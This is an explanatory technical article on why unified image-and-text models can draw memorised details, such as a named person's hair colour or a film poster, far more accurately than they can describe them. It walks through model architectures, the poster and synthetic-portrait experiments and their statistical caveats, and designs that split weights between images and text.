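# Separate pathways for visual and verbal knowledge in models trained on images and text

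## How one model handles both text and images

A unified multimodal model takes in and produces both text and images. Older systems usually joined a language model to a separate image generator, but a unified model processes both kinds of data in one transformer, the neural-network design behind current language models. Even so, it often can't accurately describe things it can draw. In *Modal Aphasia*, Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) found models that draw a thing accurately from its name alone but get the same details wrong in writing.

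The researchers generated portraits of 600 fictional people, gave each a name, and trained models to draw the portrait when given the name. Suppose the portrait of Halsey Welson, a name from the paper, has blue hair, one of the six hair colours in the set. A model then needs the same fact to respond correctly to "draw Halsey Welson" and "what colour is Halsey Welson's hair?"

### From a name to a word or a picture

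Janus-Pro, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, is the easiest model to trace. A tokenizer first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with an integer from a list of about 100,000. Each integer has its own vector, which contains 4,096 numbers in the 7-billion-parameter version that Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Janus-Pro*.

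These vectors enter the backbone, the main transformer, which is separate from the parts that encode and decode images. The backbone of Janus-Pro has 30 layers. Each layer outputs an updated vector for each token, called the token's hidden state at that layer.

Two operations inside each layer change the hidden states. Attention moves information between tokens. For token $i$, the layer computes a weight $a_{ij}$ for each token $j$ up to and including $i$, and adds the weighted sum

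$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j$$

to the hidden state of $i$, where $v_j$ is a vector computed from the hidden state of token $j$. This is how the position after the question mark can pick up anything about Halsey Welson. Later tokens contribute nothing to earlier ones, a restriction known as causal attention. The feed-forward layer then processes each token separately. Researchers think that much factual knowledge lies in its weights: when a vector that represents a particular name comes in, the layer adds a further vector that carries properties associated with the name.

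At the end, an output head turns the last hidden state $h$ into a choice. The text head has one row of weights $w_k$ for every text token $k$, and the probability of that token is

$$p(k) = \frac{e^{w_k \cdot h}}{\sum_m e^{w_m \cdot h}}.$$

Janus-Pro has a second head of the same kind for pieces of images. DeepSeek built Janus-Pro on a language model that already had the text head, and started the image head from random weights. To generate an image, the software begins the reply with a start-of-image marker and uses the image head from there on. For an answer in words, it uses the text head.

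Since the heads have different weights, a hidden state could greatly raise the scores of the image pieces that make up blue hair but hardly raise the score of the word "blue". The hidden states also differ between the two runs, but if both prompts begin with the name ("Halsey Welson: draw a portrait" and "Halsey Welson: what colour is the hair?"), they are identical at the name, because causal attention prevents anything later from affecting them. Whatever separates a good portrait from a bad answer must then arise after the name.

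### Three ways to produce an image

All the models relevant here write text one token at a time, each conditioned on the tokens before it. They differ in how they make images, and papers classify them inconsistently. *Understanding Unified VLMs* (2026) divides the field into autoregressive models, which predict tokens in sequence, and masked-diffusion models, which start from a fully masked sequence and uncover it. *UniRect-CoT* (2026) counts masked autoregressive models as autoregressive and contrasts them with models that add diffusion, while *Generation Enhances Understanding in Unified Multimodal Models via Multi-Representation Generation* (2026) treats autoregressive, masked autoregressive and diffusion generation as three separate methods. The three-way division is the most useful for questions about recall, because the backbone does something different in each method.

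Janus-Pro represents an image as a sequence of codes from a vocabulary separate from the one it uses for text. This vocabulary is the 16,384-entry codebook of a separately trained image tokenizer. The tokenizer shrinks the image by a factor of 16 in each direction, so a 384 by 384 pixel image becomes a 24 by 24 grid of 576 codes (the documentation in AIFrontierLab's *Janus Pro* gives the same number). To generate an image, the backbone predicts the first code, takes it back as input through a small adaptor, predicts the next, and continues to the end of the grid. The tokenizer's decoder then converts the codes into pixels.

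The training objective comes from the model's predecessor, which has the same architecture. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Janus*, used the ordinary language-model loss, $-\sum_i \log P(x_i \mid x_{<i})$, and for drawing tasks they summed it over the image codes only. They also used classifier-free guidance, a standard trick for making images follow the prompt more closely. For every code the model computes one score with the prompt, $l_c$, and one with the prompt blanked out, $l_u$, and combines them:

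$$l_g = l_u + s\,(l_c - l_u), \qquad s = 5.$$

A code that scores 2 with the name and 1 without it ends up at 6. The model samples written answers from the unadjusted probabilities. So a weak association between a name and blue hair might appear in a portrait but not in a written answer, even if it were equally strong in both runs.

Harmon works by filling in blanks. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harmonizing Visual Representations for Unified Multimodal Understanding and Generation*, placed a language model between the encoder and the decoder of a masked autoregressive image generator. At the start every patch of the image is hidden, so the encoder has only a set of placeholder vectors to process. These go to the backbone after the prompt, where attention lets them pick up information from the name. The decoder uses the result to predict some of the hidden patches, the encoder takes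 in the patches finished so far, and the cycle repeats, 64 times in all. With $N$ patches in total, the number still hidden after pass $k$ is

$$m_k = N \cos\!\left(\frac{k}{2 \cdot 64}\,\pi\right).$$

Halfway through the passes, about 71% of the image is still missing, so the model fills in most of it later, when it can use the many parts it has already finished as context.

Harmon represents image patches as continuous vectors, without a codebook. A small network outside the backbone generates each patch by removing noise step by step. The backbone passes updated vectors to a decoder instead of choosing image tokens, while its text head predicts words in the usual way. Harmon uses one image encoder for both generating and interpreting images. Janus-Pro uses two, because its developers believed that answering questions about a picture requires high-level content, while generating one requires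 fine detail.

Diffusion goes further in treating the image as a whole. The clearest account is that of Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Transfusion*, who trained one transformer on text tokens and continuous image patches together. During training they take a compressed image $x_0$ and mix it with random noise $\epsilon$,

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,$$

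where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls as the noise level $t$ rises. The model has to predict the noise, and the squared error of that prediction is the image loss. The total loss is the text loss plus a constant times the image loss, so both shape the same weights.

To generate an image, a Transfusion model first produces a begin-of-image token through its text head. The software then appends a full set of patches containing pure noise. The backbone processes all the patches at once, and attention within the image runs in both directions, so the top left corner can depend on the bottom right. The model predicts the noise, and the software removes part of it and overwrites the patches with the cleaner version. This repeats until an image remains. After an end-of-image token, the model goes back to writing text.

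BAGEL, from ByteDance, uses a close relative called rectified flow, a form of flow matching. Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Properties in Unified Multimodal Pretraining*, predict text by next token and images by this method, and they send the image tokens under construction through a separate set of weights while all tokens share attention. Rectified flow draws a straight line from noise to image and trains the model on the direction of travel. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), a Meta study in the Transfusion framework, has the network predict the finished image $x_0$ from the current state $x_t$ and converts the prediction into a velocity,

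$$v = \frac{x_0 - x_t}{1-t},$$

where $t$ runs from 0 (noise) to 1 (image). A solver takes 25 steps along these velocities, each of which updates all 256 image tokens.

Generating one image takes 576 predictions in Janus-Pro, 64 passes in Harmon and 25 in the Meta study, not counting the extra passes for guidance. A one-letter multiple-choice answer can take a single pass.

Some products that chat and draw use a separate model for each task. In this design, which Deng and colleagues call external-diffuser, a language model passes a short summary of the request to a diffusion model, which makes the picture. In the Janus paper, Wu and colleagues say this isn't a truly unified model, because the language model can't draw. If one network holds the knowledge of what a thing looks like and another answers questions, that separation is enough to explain a mismatch between drawing and describing.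 Aerni and colleagues similarly call the mismatch unsurprising in early systems assembled from separately trained parts.

### Four tasks that are easy to confuse

The usual terms for a unified model's abilities, "generation" and "understanding," are too broad for studying what a model remembers. That requires distinguishing the following tasks.

| Task | Input | Output | Is the detail in the input? |
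|---|---|---|---|
| Name to image | "Draw Halsey Welson" | A portrait | No |
| Name to words | "What colour is Halsey Welson's hair?" | "Blue" | No |
| Image to words | The portrait | A caption | Yes |
| Image plus question to answer | The portrait and "What colour is the hair?" | "Blue" | Yes |

Only the name-to-image and name-to-words tasks test memory, because a model that has never encountered Halsey Welson can still caption the portrait well. Visual recall is accuracy at drawing the right details from a name alone, and verbal recall is accuracy at stating them. The recall gap is visual recall minus verbal recall on the same facts.

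Li, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?*, set this up with some care. They write a fact as a triplet of entity, attribute and value, for instance (Arvenbrock, jersey number, 10). The training prompt asks for an image of Arvenbrock's jersey without mentioning the number, and the 10 appears only in the picture. For a set of such facts they compute

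$$\Delta = A_{\text{vis}} - A_{\text{text}},$$

where $A_{\text{vis}}$ is the share of facts that the model draws correctly and $A_{\text{text}}$ the share that it states correctly when asked, say, "What number is on Arvenbrock's jersey?" with no image in the input.

The usual benchmarks don't measure either quantity. Chen and colleagues report that the larger Janus-Pro scores 79.2 on MMBench, a set of questions about pictures, and 0.80 on GenEval, which tests whether a generated image matches its prompt. A model could do well on both without remembering anything about any particular name, because MMBench provides the picture and GenEval's prompts specify the objects, colours and positions to draw. The "visual understanding" score in *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* likewise comes from 16 benchmarks in which the model is given an image.

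The boundary is also easy to cross by accident. If a user asks for a portrait and then asks for the person's hair colour in the same conversation, the portrait may still be among the model's inputs. The model would then be answering from an image and a question instead of from a name alone. Aerni and colleagues ran each ChatGPT query in a new conversation for this reason.

### Stored, present and expressed

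To say that a model "knows" Halsey Welson's hair colour can mean several things, and the explanations of the recall gap depend on which.

A model has stored a fact if, because of its trained weights, some prompt that doesn't contain the fact can bring it out. The weights don't change between prompts, so a stored fact is stored whether the user asks for a drawing or an answer. To pin down where facts are stored, Aerni and colleagues trained only the backbones of Janus-Pro and Harmon and froze everything else, including the encoders and decoders. If the trained model reliably draws Halsey Welson with blue hair, the link between name and colour must be in the backbone's weights. The model may still be unable to state the colour in words, because the weights could connect the name to the image codes for blue hair without connecting it to the word "blue".

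A fact is present in a hidden state if it can be recovered from that vector. Presence is narrower than storage because it depends on the prompt, the token and the layer. The hair colour might be present at layer 20 while the model draws the top of the head, but absent from every position after a written question. Researchers usually test for presence with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the property from hidden states. For hair colour, the probe would have a weight vector $u_c$ and a bias $b_c$ for each of the six colours, and would pick the colour with the highest $u_c \cdot h + b_c$.

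A fact is expressed if it appears in the output, as a word or as pixels. A fact can be present in a model without being expressed, even in language models that don't process images. In *Revealing economic facts* (2025), a linear model fitted to hidden states with a few dozen labelled examples often estimated economic statistics more accurately than the language model's own written answers, across models from 1 to 70 billion parameters. *Inside-Out* (2025) defines a model as having hidden knowledge if some scoring rule that reads its internal state sorts right answers from wrong ones better than every rule limited to what the model outputs. Across three language models, its internal scoring method found more knowledge than any external one, by 40% on average in relative terms. In both studies, as in all probing, the probe can find information in a hidden state that the model never uses.

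A model can also express a fact it hasn't stored, by guessing. With six hair colours to choose from, a model that has learned nothing will guess correctly about one time in six, so a single correct answer or portrait is weak evidence that it has stored the fact.

Suppose a model draws Halsey Welson with blue hair every time but answers "black" when asked for the hair colour. The portraits show that the model has stored the colour blue. Its answer fits two explanations equally well. The question may never have brought blue into the hidden states from which the model answers, or blue may have been present there but the text head scored "black" higher.

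## What models can draw but not describe

To compare visual and verbal recall, Aerni and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5, a commercial product, on film posters that had presumably appeared many times in its training data. They also made synthetic portraits and patterns, so that they knew exactly what a model had learned and from which images. A year later, Li and colleagues ran a similar test on three other models, using short facts such as the number on a jersey. Both groups found large gaps between visual and verbal recall, though some of the individual scores are weaker evidence than they appear to be.

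### Nine film posters

Websites often show a famous film poster beside the film's title but rarely describe it in detail, so posters are a good test of whether a model can learn a picture without learning the words for it. In August 2025 Aerni and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5 to reproduce each of nine detailed, well-known posters from memory, once as an image and once, in a separate conversation, as a written description. They told the model to make the description accurate and to leave out anything that isn't on the poster. They also checked by hand that ChatGPT hadn't searched the web.

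Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model that can read images, graded the images and descriptions. It first compared each one with the real poster and noted what was right, wrong, missing or invented. From these notes it compiled one list of requirements per poster, then checked both the image and the description against that list. Aerni and colleagues ran the grading three times and corrected the lists by hand.

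The list of requirements for the *Harry Potter and the Chamber of Secrets* poster has 17 items. Thirteen are things the poster should show, such as Harry's round glasses and the stone arches of Hogwarts. The other four are characters it shouldn't show: Draco Malfoy, Dumbledore, Snape and Fawkes the phoenix. ChatGPT's image met 16 requirements and its description met 10. The description had Harry holding a lit wand instead of the Sword of Gryffindor, and Dobby as a giant figure behind Harry instead of a face in the lower left corner. It also gave all four absent characters a place in the composition, with Dumbledore looking down from the upper left and Malfoy below Snape on the right.

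All four characters appear in the film, so the description reads like a sensible guess by someone who knows the story but has never seen the poster.

On average across the nine posters, the descriptions failed about 45% of the requirements and the images failed about 6%. The images contained no invented characters or objects. The counts below come from one of the three grading runs.

| Poster | Requirements | Met by description | Met by image | Inventions in description |
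|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Dark Knight | 16 | 8 | 16 | 3 |
| The Matrix | 19 | 11 | 16 | 1 |
| Inception | 11 | 7 | 10 | 1 |
| Star Wars (1977) | 17 | 9 | 17 | 0 |
| The Empire Strikes Back | 16 | 7 | 16 | 3 |
| Harry Potter and the Chamber of Secrets | 17 | 10 | 16 | 4 |
| Back to the Future | 19 | 15 | 19 | 1 |
| The Return of the King | 13 | 5 | 13 | 4 |
| The Fellowship of the Ring | 15 | 8 | 14 | 3 |
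| Total | 143 | 80 | 137 | 20 |

The grader added a "should not be present" item to a list only after finding that invention in ChatGPT's output, and it found inventions only in the descriptions. The descriptions were therefore almost certain to fail these items, so their failure rate of 20 out of 21 means little. The lack of inventions in the images is more informative, because the grader looked for them there too. Of the 122 requirements that remain without these items, the descriptions fail 43 (35%) and the images fail 6 (5%), so the ratio is still about seven to one.

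Nineteen of those 43 failures are omissions. These are poor evidence of ignorance, because a description can leave out the background, but an image has to show something there. The other 24 are false statements in the descriptions, compared with 3 wrong details in the images.

The grader may even have been lenient with the text. For the Harry Potter poster, it counted three failures among the 13 things that should be there, but there are four. The published description gets the sword, Dobby and Ron wrong and never mentions the green colour scheme. It puts Ron and Hermione on opposite sides of Harry, while the poster puts them on the same side, so confusing left and right wouldn't explain the error about Ron.

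Two of the researchers' choices favoured the images. When ChatGPT returned several versions of a poster, they kept the most accurate one, but they didn't select among descriptions. They report that the versions differed mostly in sharpness and colour, so the selection can't explain much of the gap. They also tolerated small changes to the actors' faces, because they suspect that OpenAI blurs faces in its training data. The three grading runs all judged the same image and the same description of each poster, so the error bars show only how noisy the grader is. A second description of the same poster might have changed the score by more.

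A bigger problem is that OpenAI hasn't published how ChatGPT-5 makes images, so we can't rule out that a separate model draws them. Aerni and colleagues think a shared representation of text and images is likely, since ChatGPT can edit a picture accurately over several messages. They accept that GPT-5 may still call a separate sub-model, but expect it to use representations that the system could also decode into text.

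In later OpenAI systems, a language model can improve a picture by rewriting the prompt. *GenOlympiad* (2026) kept the image model GPT-Image-2.5 fixed and had the language model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the prompts. The strict score rose from 14.9 to 33.0, while a smaller rewriting model made almost no difference. *WorldCast* (2026) suggests that a paired language model of this kind may explain why OpenAI's image models lead its benchmark.

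Dumbledore's absence from the upper left of the picture suggests that the visual details came from the weights that draw. If ChatGPT-5 had drawn the posters by first writing out a full description and then following it, a description with Dumbledore in the upper left would probably have put him there. His absence doesn't show whether the same network also wrote the description.

Aerni and colleagues refer to "leading frontier models" in their abstract, but their poster results come from ChatGPT-5 alone. They excluded Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, Grok 3, Grok 4 and the original versions of Janus-Pro and Harmon because none could accurately reproduce any of the posters. This is reasonable, since a model that can't draw a poster has no visual recall to compare with its verbal recall, but it leaves open how common the gap is among commercial models. *Gen-Searcher* (2026) found that a later system,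 Google's Nano Banana Pro, still got fine visual details wrong when drawing real subjects from memory, without reference images.

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the poster test on a 2026 frontier model, so the result is for a system from August 2025. OpenAI released a new image model that December, according to Fortune's *OpenAI releases new image model* (2025). The Next Web's *OpenAI's new image model reasons before it draws* describes an OpenAI model that also searches the web for context. A repeat of the test would have to rule out such searches.

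### Portraits with random names

The experiments on Janus-Pro and Harmon remove the doubt about a hidden second model, because all the training took place in the backbone.

Aerni and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash Image to generate the 600 portraits, one for each combination of eye colour (four options), hair colour (six), hairstyle (five) and accessory (five). Other features, such as age and face shape, varied at random so that the portraits would look like different people. The researchers then assigned names at random, taking first names from American baby-name lists of 1880 to 1903 and surnames from the 2010 census. Because a name gives no hint of the face, neither model could work out a plausible answer from general knowledge, as ChatGPT seems to have done with Harry Potter.

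Janus-Pro was trained for 1,900 steps of 32 images each, or about a hundred repetitions per portrait. None of the training examples described a person's attributes in words.

The researchers scored the drawings by having a vision-language model identify the four attributes in each generated portrait. They scored verbal recall with one multiple-choice question for each attribute of each person, 2,400 in total, with every possible value offered as an answer. Guessing would score 25% on eye colour, 20% on hairstyle, 20% on accessories and about 17% on hair colour, an average of about 20%, and portraits drawn by guessing would score about the same.

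Both models' written answers were barely above 20% accurate overall. Their portraits were about three times as accurate, somewhere above 60%. Drawing accuracy also varied by attribute. Janus-Pro got hair colour right more often than eye colour, probably because eyes take up so little of a portrait. The written answers stayed close to chance whether the model drew the attribute well or badly. With scores this low, though, a weak relation between drawing and describing would be hard to detect.

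The test favored the text side. Its multiple-choice questions showed the model the right word and let it guess, unlike an open request for a description. When a model's answer wasn't a single letter, the researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro to match it to an option. If that failed, they dropped the answer instead of counting it as wrong. This probably raised the text score, so the true gap may be larger.

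Aerni and colleagues used tinyMMLU, a shortened version of a standard multiple-choice exam, to check whether fine-tuning on pictures had damaged the models' general ability to answer questions. Both models did about as well after the training on faces as before it. Janus-Pro went from 45% to 47%, and Harmon went from 43% to 46%.

Harmon is the less convincing example of the two because its text ability was limited from the start. Its one clear verbal success, an above-chance score on accessories, is also hard to interpret because the researchers dropped its incoherent answers. To account for its weak language skills, they gave it a control task in which a written description of the portrait replaced the name in each question. They translated the attribute values in the description into German so that Harmon couldn't simply copy a word from the question into its answer. For example, a question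 might mention *blaue Haare*, and the correct option would be "blue". Harmon did poorly for such an easy task, but clearly better than chance, while its answers from names alone stayed near chance. Its weak language skills explain part of the low score, but not why it does worse when the information has to come from memory.

### Made-up words for shapes and positions

The second experiment tests something closer to a concept, since a model could memorise 600 portraits without linking any part of a name to any part of a picture. Aerni and colleagues made 840 simple images, one for every combination of seven shapes, six colours, five background patterns and four positions. They gave each of these 22 values a made-up word, such as "leamasifer" for a triangle. The prompt for each image contains the four words that apply to it.

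The researchers trained both models on 672 images and held back 168 combinations, a fifth of the total. Both drew the held-back combinations with high accuracy, which they could not have done by memorising whole prompts, so they had learned what each word contributes to a picture. An ordinary image-processing program scored the pictures, which avoids any bias from using a language model as judge.

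The researchers then asked about each word separately, for instance whether "pectatinul" means red, turquoise, yellow, green, blue or purple. Both models answered far less accurately than they drew. Janus-Pro put the shape in the correct position in about 97% of images, but it answered fewer position questions correctly than the 25% expected from guessing. It answered about 23% of shape questions correctly, compared with about 14% expected from guessing, even though shapes were among the things it drew less well.

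These percentages rest on very few questions. There are only four position words, so three training runs give at most 12 answers. A score below 25% means no more than two correct, and a model that guessed would do that badly about 39% of the time, so there's no reason to think that Janus-Pro was systematically wrong about position. The shape result is similarly uncertain, since 23% is about 5 correct out of 21, and guessing would do at least that well about one time in six. The gap between drawing and describing is much better supported, because a model that could state positions as reliably as it drew them would have answered nearly all 12 questions correctly.

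The 2,400 questions about faces give a more reliable estimate of how close verbal recall is to guessing. The abstract images include held-out combinations, which provide evidence that a model can use a word correctly in new drawings without being able to translate it.

### Facts that appear only in the pictures

Li and colleagues call their protocol Knowledge Transfer Probing. It covers seven kinds of fact about an invented place called MagicWorld: the colour of a font, the number of items in a collection, the number on a jersey, the shape of a badge, the larger of two countries on a map, the stripes on a flag and the title of a book. There are 50 facts of each kind, and each fact appears in about 25 pictures with different settings or viewpoints. A language model checked the long captions and the invented names for anything that might hint at the fact.

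Li and colleagues tested three models that process images differently. BAGEL has separate weights for image generation, SenseNova-U1 works directly on pixels without a pretrained image encoder, and GLM-Omni, an in-house model, uses discrete image codes. They trained the weights for both understanding and generation, and mixed in 10,000 written questions and answers on unrelated topics. The added questions and answers address the concern that a model trained only to draw might simply be unfamiliar with the question format.

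The table gives the percentage of facts each model drew correctly and the percentage it stated correctly after this training. Li and colleagues call this condition direct transfer because the models had not practiced answering questions about any of the invented things.

| Fact | Chance | BAGEL drawn | BAGEL stated | GLM-Omni drawn | GLM-Omni stated | SenseNova-U1 drawn | SenseNova-U1 stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
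| Font colour | 16.7 | 20 | 14 | 70 | 16 | 32 | 20 |
| Item count | 25 | 42 | 14 | 46 | 24 | 34 | 32 |
| Jersey number | 0 | 4 | 0 | 72 | 2 | 88 | 0 |
| Badge shape | 20 | 58 | 10 | 88 | 20 | 98 | 20 |
| Larger country | 50 | 60 | 24 | 24 | 40 | 98 | 68 |
| Flag stripes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 62 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Book title | 0 | 36 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 78 | 0 |
| Average | 16.0 | 31.4 | 8.9 | 54.0 | 14.6 | 61.1 | 20.0 |

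The average recall gap is about 23 percentage points for BAGEL, 39 for GLM-Omni and 41 for SenseNova-U1.

Jersey numbers are the clearest case. SenseNova-U1 drew 44 of the 50 correctly (88%) but stated none correctly. The numbers run from 0 to 99, so a guess has about a 1% chance of being right, which the table rounds down to zero. Both tests required the exact number, and the drawing also had to include the player's name. With only 50 questions, a score of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%, which is still far below 88%.

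The wrong answers can be as detailed as the invented parts of ChatGPT's posters. When asked about a player called Dulmark, SenseNova-U1 wrote that the large white number in the middle of the jersey was 69. The correct number is 31. This version of the model had additional training, but it still described an image when it hadn't been given one.

SenseNova-U1's score of 68% on the larger country is the best evidence of facts passing from pictures into words. Guessing would produce 34 or more correct answers out of 50 less than 1% of the time. But the table has twelve verbal scores with a chance level above zero, and there is a roughly 9% probability that at least one of them would look this good by luck. BAGEL and GLM-Omni both scored below chance on the same questions. Li and colleagues describe the overall result as direct but uneven transfer. These figures make transfer without further training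 plausible for one model and one kind of fact.

Guessing also makes the gap look smaller when there are few options. Suppose a model knows a share $q$ of the facts and guesses among $k$ equally likely options for the rest. Its accuracy is then

$$A = q + \frac{1-q}{k}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q = \frac{kA-1}{k-1}.$$

With two countries to choose from, SenseNova-U1's 98% in drawings corresponds to knowing 96% of the facts, and its 68% in words corresponds to knowing 36%, so the 30-point gap in the table becomes 60 points. The formula only works if the model picks one of the two options. BAGEL stated the larger country correctly 24% of the time. Tossing a coin for each question would almost never give a score that low, so BAGEL must have been doing something other than guessing evenly between the two names.

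Li and colleagues judged images and written answers by different rules. A vision-language model checked the images and accepted some spelling errors in book titles, up to three wrong letters in a title of more than ten characters. A written answer had to match the correct one apart from capitals and punctuation. This favours the images for book titles, but spelling tolerance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between 78% and 0%.

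For countries, the scoring rules favor the written answer instead. A drawing counted only if both country names were legible and the sizes were right, while the written answer needed no drawn labels. GLM-Omni got 24% right when drawing and 40% when writing, the only case in the table where the written score is higher. It also drew only 16% of book titles correctly, so it probably failed many of the maps because of their lettering. The higher written score doesn't show good verbal recall either, since 40% is below chance.

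Li and colleagues also took the drawing prompts from the training set, while the written questions were new to the models. A model might therefore draw well partly because it had seen the same caption before. Their test had no held-out combinations like those in the abstract images, where Janus-Pro and Harmon drew well from prompts they had never seen.

### Four candidate explanations

These results establish that the gap exists in several quite different models. Four explanations could account for it.

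- Separate weights: the parameters that turn a name into a picture may be different from those that turn it into words, as they partly are in BAGEL by design.
- Separate representations inside shared weights: the same parameters may handle both tasks but encode "blue" for drawing in a direction of the hidden state that the text head doesn't use.
- The training signal: the models received a great deal of practice in drawing Halsey Welson and none in describing her, so nothing pushed them to connect her name to the word "blue".
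- The way a model produces its output: drawing spreads recall over many passes through the network, while a one-letter answer may have only one.

The training signal explains how a network developed, while the other two explanations, separate weights and separate representations, describe the network as it is now. Training a model to draw something but not describe it could have produced either kind of separation, so evidence for the training explanation doesn't count against the other two.

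## Separate weights for images and text

The most literal explanation of the recall gap is that the model doesn't use the weights linking Halsey Welson to blue hair when it answers a question about her. This could easily happen in the many unified models that process image tokens and text tokens with different weights.

### One block with two feed-forward layers

The mildest form of the split uses the same attention weights for all tokens but gives each block two feed-forward layers, one for text tokens and one for image tokens. The idea goes back at least to *VLMo* (2021), which describes a model for retrieval and classification. The model's lower blocks had separate feed-forward layers for images and language, and its top blocks had one for both.

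Leaving out normalisation, a block of this kind updates the hidden state $h_i$ of token $i$ in two steps:

$$h'_i = h_i + \sum_j a_{ij} v_j, \qquad h''_i = h'_i + F_{m(i)}(h'_i).$$

Here $m(i)$ is "text" or "image", depending on the token. The feed-forward layer $F_m$ is roughly a sum of many small units,

$$F_m(x) = \sum_r g(u_r \cdot x)\, w_r,$$

where $g$ is close to zero unless its input is positive. Each unit compares the incoming vector with a fixed vector $u_r$ and, if they match, adds another fixed vector $w_r$. A unit could store Halsey Welson's hair colour by matching her name and adding a vector that stands for blue hair.

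A written answer can't use that unit if it is in $F_{\text{image}}$. If the prompt is "Halsey Welson: draw a portrait", the name tokens go through $F_{\text{text}}$, and attention copies information about the name to the image positions, where $F_{\text{image}}$ processes it. A unit in $F_{\text{image}}$ can then correctly add blue hair to the portrait. If the prompt is "Halsey Welson: what colour is the hair?", attention copies the same information to the end of the question, where $F_{\text{text}}$ processes it. $F_{\text{image}}$ never runs, so nothing stored in it can affect the answer.

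The fact could also be in $F_{\text{text}}$, in a unit that adds blue hair to the representation of the name, where both the portrait and the answer could use it. Training on portraits alone can create such a unit. The error in a portrait depends partly on what attention copies from the name, so training also adjusts the text weights that produced it. A model with split feed-forward layers can therefore store a fact where text can't use it, but it won't necessarily do so.

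The default model in *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* has this design, so all the paper's results on transfer between images and text come from a network that is already partly split. The model has 2.3 billion weights and uses 1.5 billion of them for any one token. The other 0.8 billion, about a third, are unused when it answers a text-only question.

### BAGEL's two branches

BAGEL takes the split much further. Deng and colleagues started from Qwen2.5, an existing language model, and copied all its trainable weights to make a second full-size transformer. They call the original the understanding expert and the copy the generation expert. The understanding expert processes text and the encoded version of any picture the model has to interpret. The generation expert processes only the compressed image tokens used for drawing. BAGEL has 14 billion weights, 7 billion of which are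 active for any one token.

The experts exchange information through attention, which runs over the whole sequence at every layer. Each token's contribution comes from its own expert's weights,

$$v_j = V_{m(j)}\, h_j,$$

where $m(j)$ now picks out the expert, but a token in one expert can receive contributions from tokens in the other. This is how the name in a prompt affects a drawing.

Information from image generation reaches later text only through the finished image, because later text tokens can't attend to the noisy tokens from which BAGEL produces it. Whatever the generation expert adds while drawing Arvenbrock's jersey can therefore affect a written answer only if the finished picture is still in the conversation. If a user asks for the jersey number in a new conversation, BAGEL answers without using the generation expert.

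One expert began as a copy of the other, so both started with everything Qwen2.5 had learned from text and could diverge only in later training. When Li and colleagues taught BAGEL their invented facts, they updated the weights for both understanding and generation, so a jersey number could have been stored in either set.

### Why developers split the weights

Developers split weights because the models then train better. Deng and colleagues compared three versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model: one with fully shared weights, one with a second set of feed-forward layers, and one with a complete second transformer. The version with a second transformer had the lowest losses, especially for generating images. Deng and colleagues suggest that generating and understanding images pull the weights toward different values. All three versions used the same amount of computation per token, but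 the one with a second transformer had about twice as many weights as the shared version, so some of the improvement may come from the extra weights.

Training from scratch gives a similar result. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) replaced shared feed-forward layers with separate ones for text and images. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, fell from 15.93 to 15.13, and the score on DPG-Bench, a test of generating images from long prompts, rose from 0.45 to 0.47.

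*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* examines the parts of the transformer more systematically. It compares five versions of one model, each trained on 50 billion text tokens and 50 billion image tokens, with models trained on text or images alone. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Shared between text and images | Change in text perplexity | Change in image loss |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward layers, attention and final normalisation | +0.272 | +0.0537 |
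| Attention and final normalisation | −0.211 | −0.0168 |
| Final normalisation only | −0.045 | −0.0064 |
| Attention only | Smaller gain than −0.211 | Smaller gain than −0.0168 |
| None of the three | About 0 | About 0 |

Sharing all the weights hurt performance, and separating only the feed-forward layers gave the best result. But the researchers chose extremely simple data to make the differences as large as possible. They measured the effect on ordinary web text by pairing it with solid-colour images, and on ordinary photographs by pairing them with text in which every word was one letter repeated. When they combined web text with real photographs, even the model with separate feed-forward layers was slightly worse (by 0.075) at predicting text than a text-only model. With video, the difference was 0.052.

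These experiments suggest that predicting text and predicting images interfere with each other by competing for capacity in a shared feed-forward layer. But pairing a solid blue square with unrelated web text can't show where a model stores what a named person looks like. The third version in the table couldn't draw a named person, because its image tokens can't attend to text.

Separate feed-forward layers helped with all four methods of encoding images that the researchers tried, but by different amounts. They lowered text perplexity by 0.266 when the model worked on raw pixels, and by only 0.024 when it used one encoder to read images and another to generate them.

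Tong and colleagues also let a network learn how to divide its weights between text and images. They used a mixture of experts, which replaces each feed-forward layer with many small ones, called experts, and a router that selects a few for each token. Their model had 256 experts per layer and used 16 for each token. The router was not designed to separate text from images, but after a trillion training tokens most experts processed mainly text. Experts for images, or for both, were more common in later layers.

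The same model used much the same experts to caption images as to generate them. Tong and colleagues compared how often the router chose each expert in the two tasks and found a correlation of at least 0.90 at every depth they examined. This counts against the idea that image generation always needs its own weights. It has little bearing on verbal recall, because a question about a name involves no image tokens and may use quite different experts from image generation. The correlation also shows only that the same experts were active, and they may have done different things in each task.

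### Splitting by data type or by task

A network can also separate the images it generates from everything else, instead of separating all images from text. *Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models* (Wu, Diao and colleagues, 2026) compares three designs built on a 1.7-billion-parameter language model. The first shares all its main layers between text and images. The second sends text through the language model and all image tokens through a new branch with random starting weights. The third, roughly like BAGEL, sends text and the images it has to interpret through the language model, and only the images it is generating through the new branch.

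In the table, "apart" means one model learned only to interpret images and another learned only to draw them. "Together" means one model learned both. Higher numbers are better.

| Design | Training | Reading text in images | Spatial and visual questions | GenEval2 (drawing) | HPSv3 (image quality) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All shared | Apart | 71.96 | 60.72 | 51.16 | 7.05 |
| All shared | Together | 72.12 | 61.77 | 51.03 | 5.92 |
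| Split by data type | Apart | 66.84 | 59.54 | 57.55 | 7.72 |
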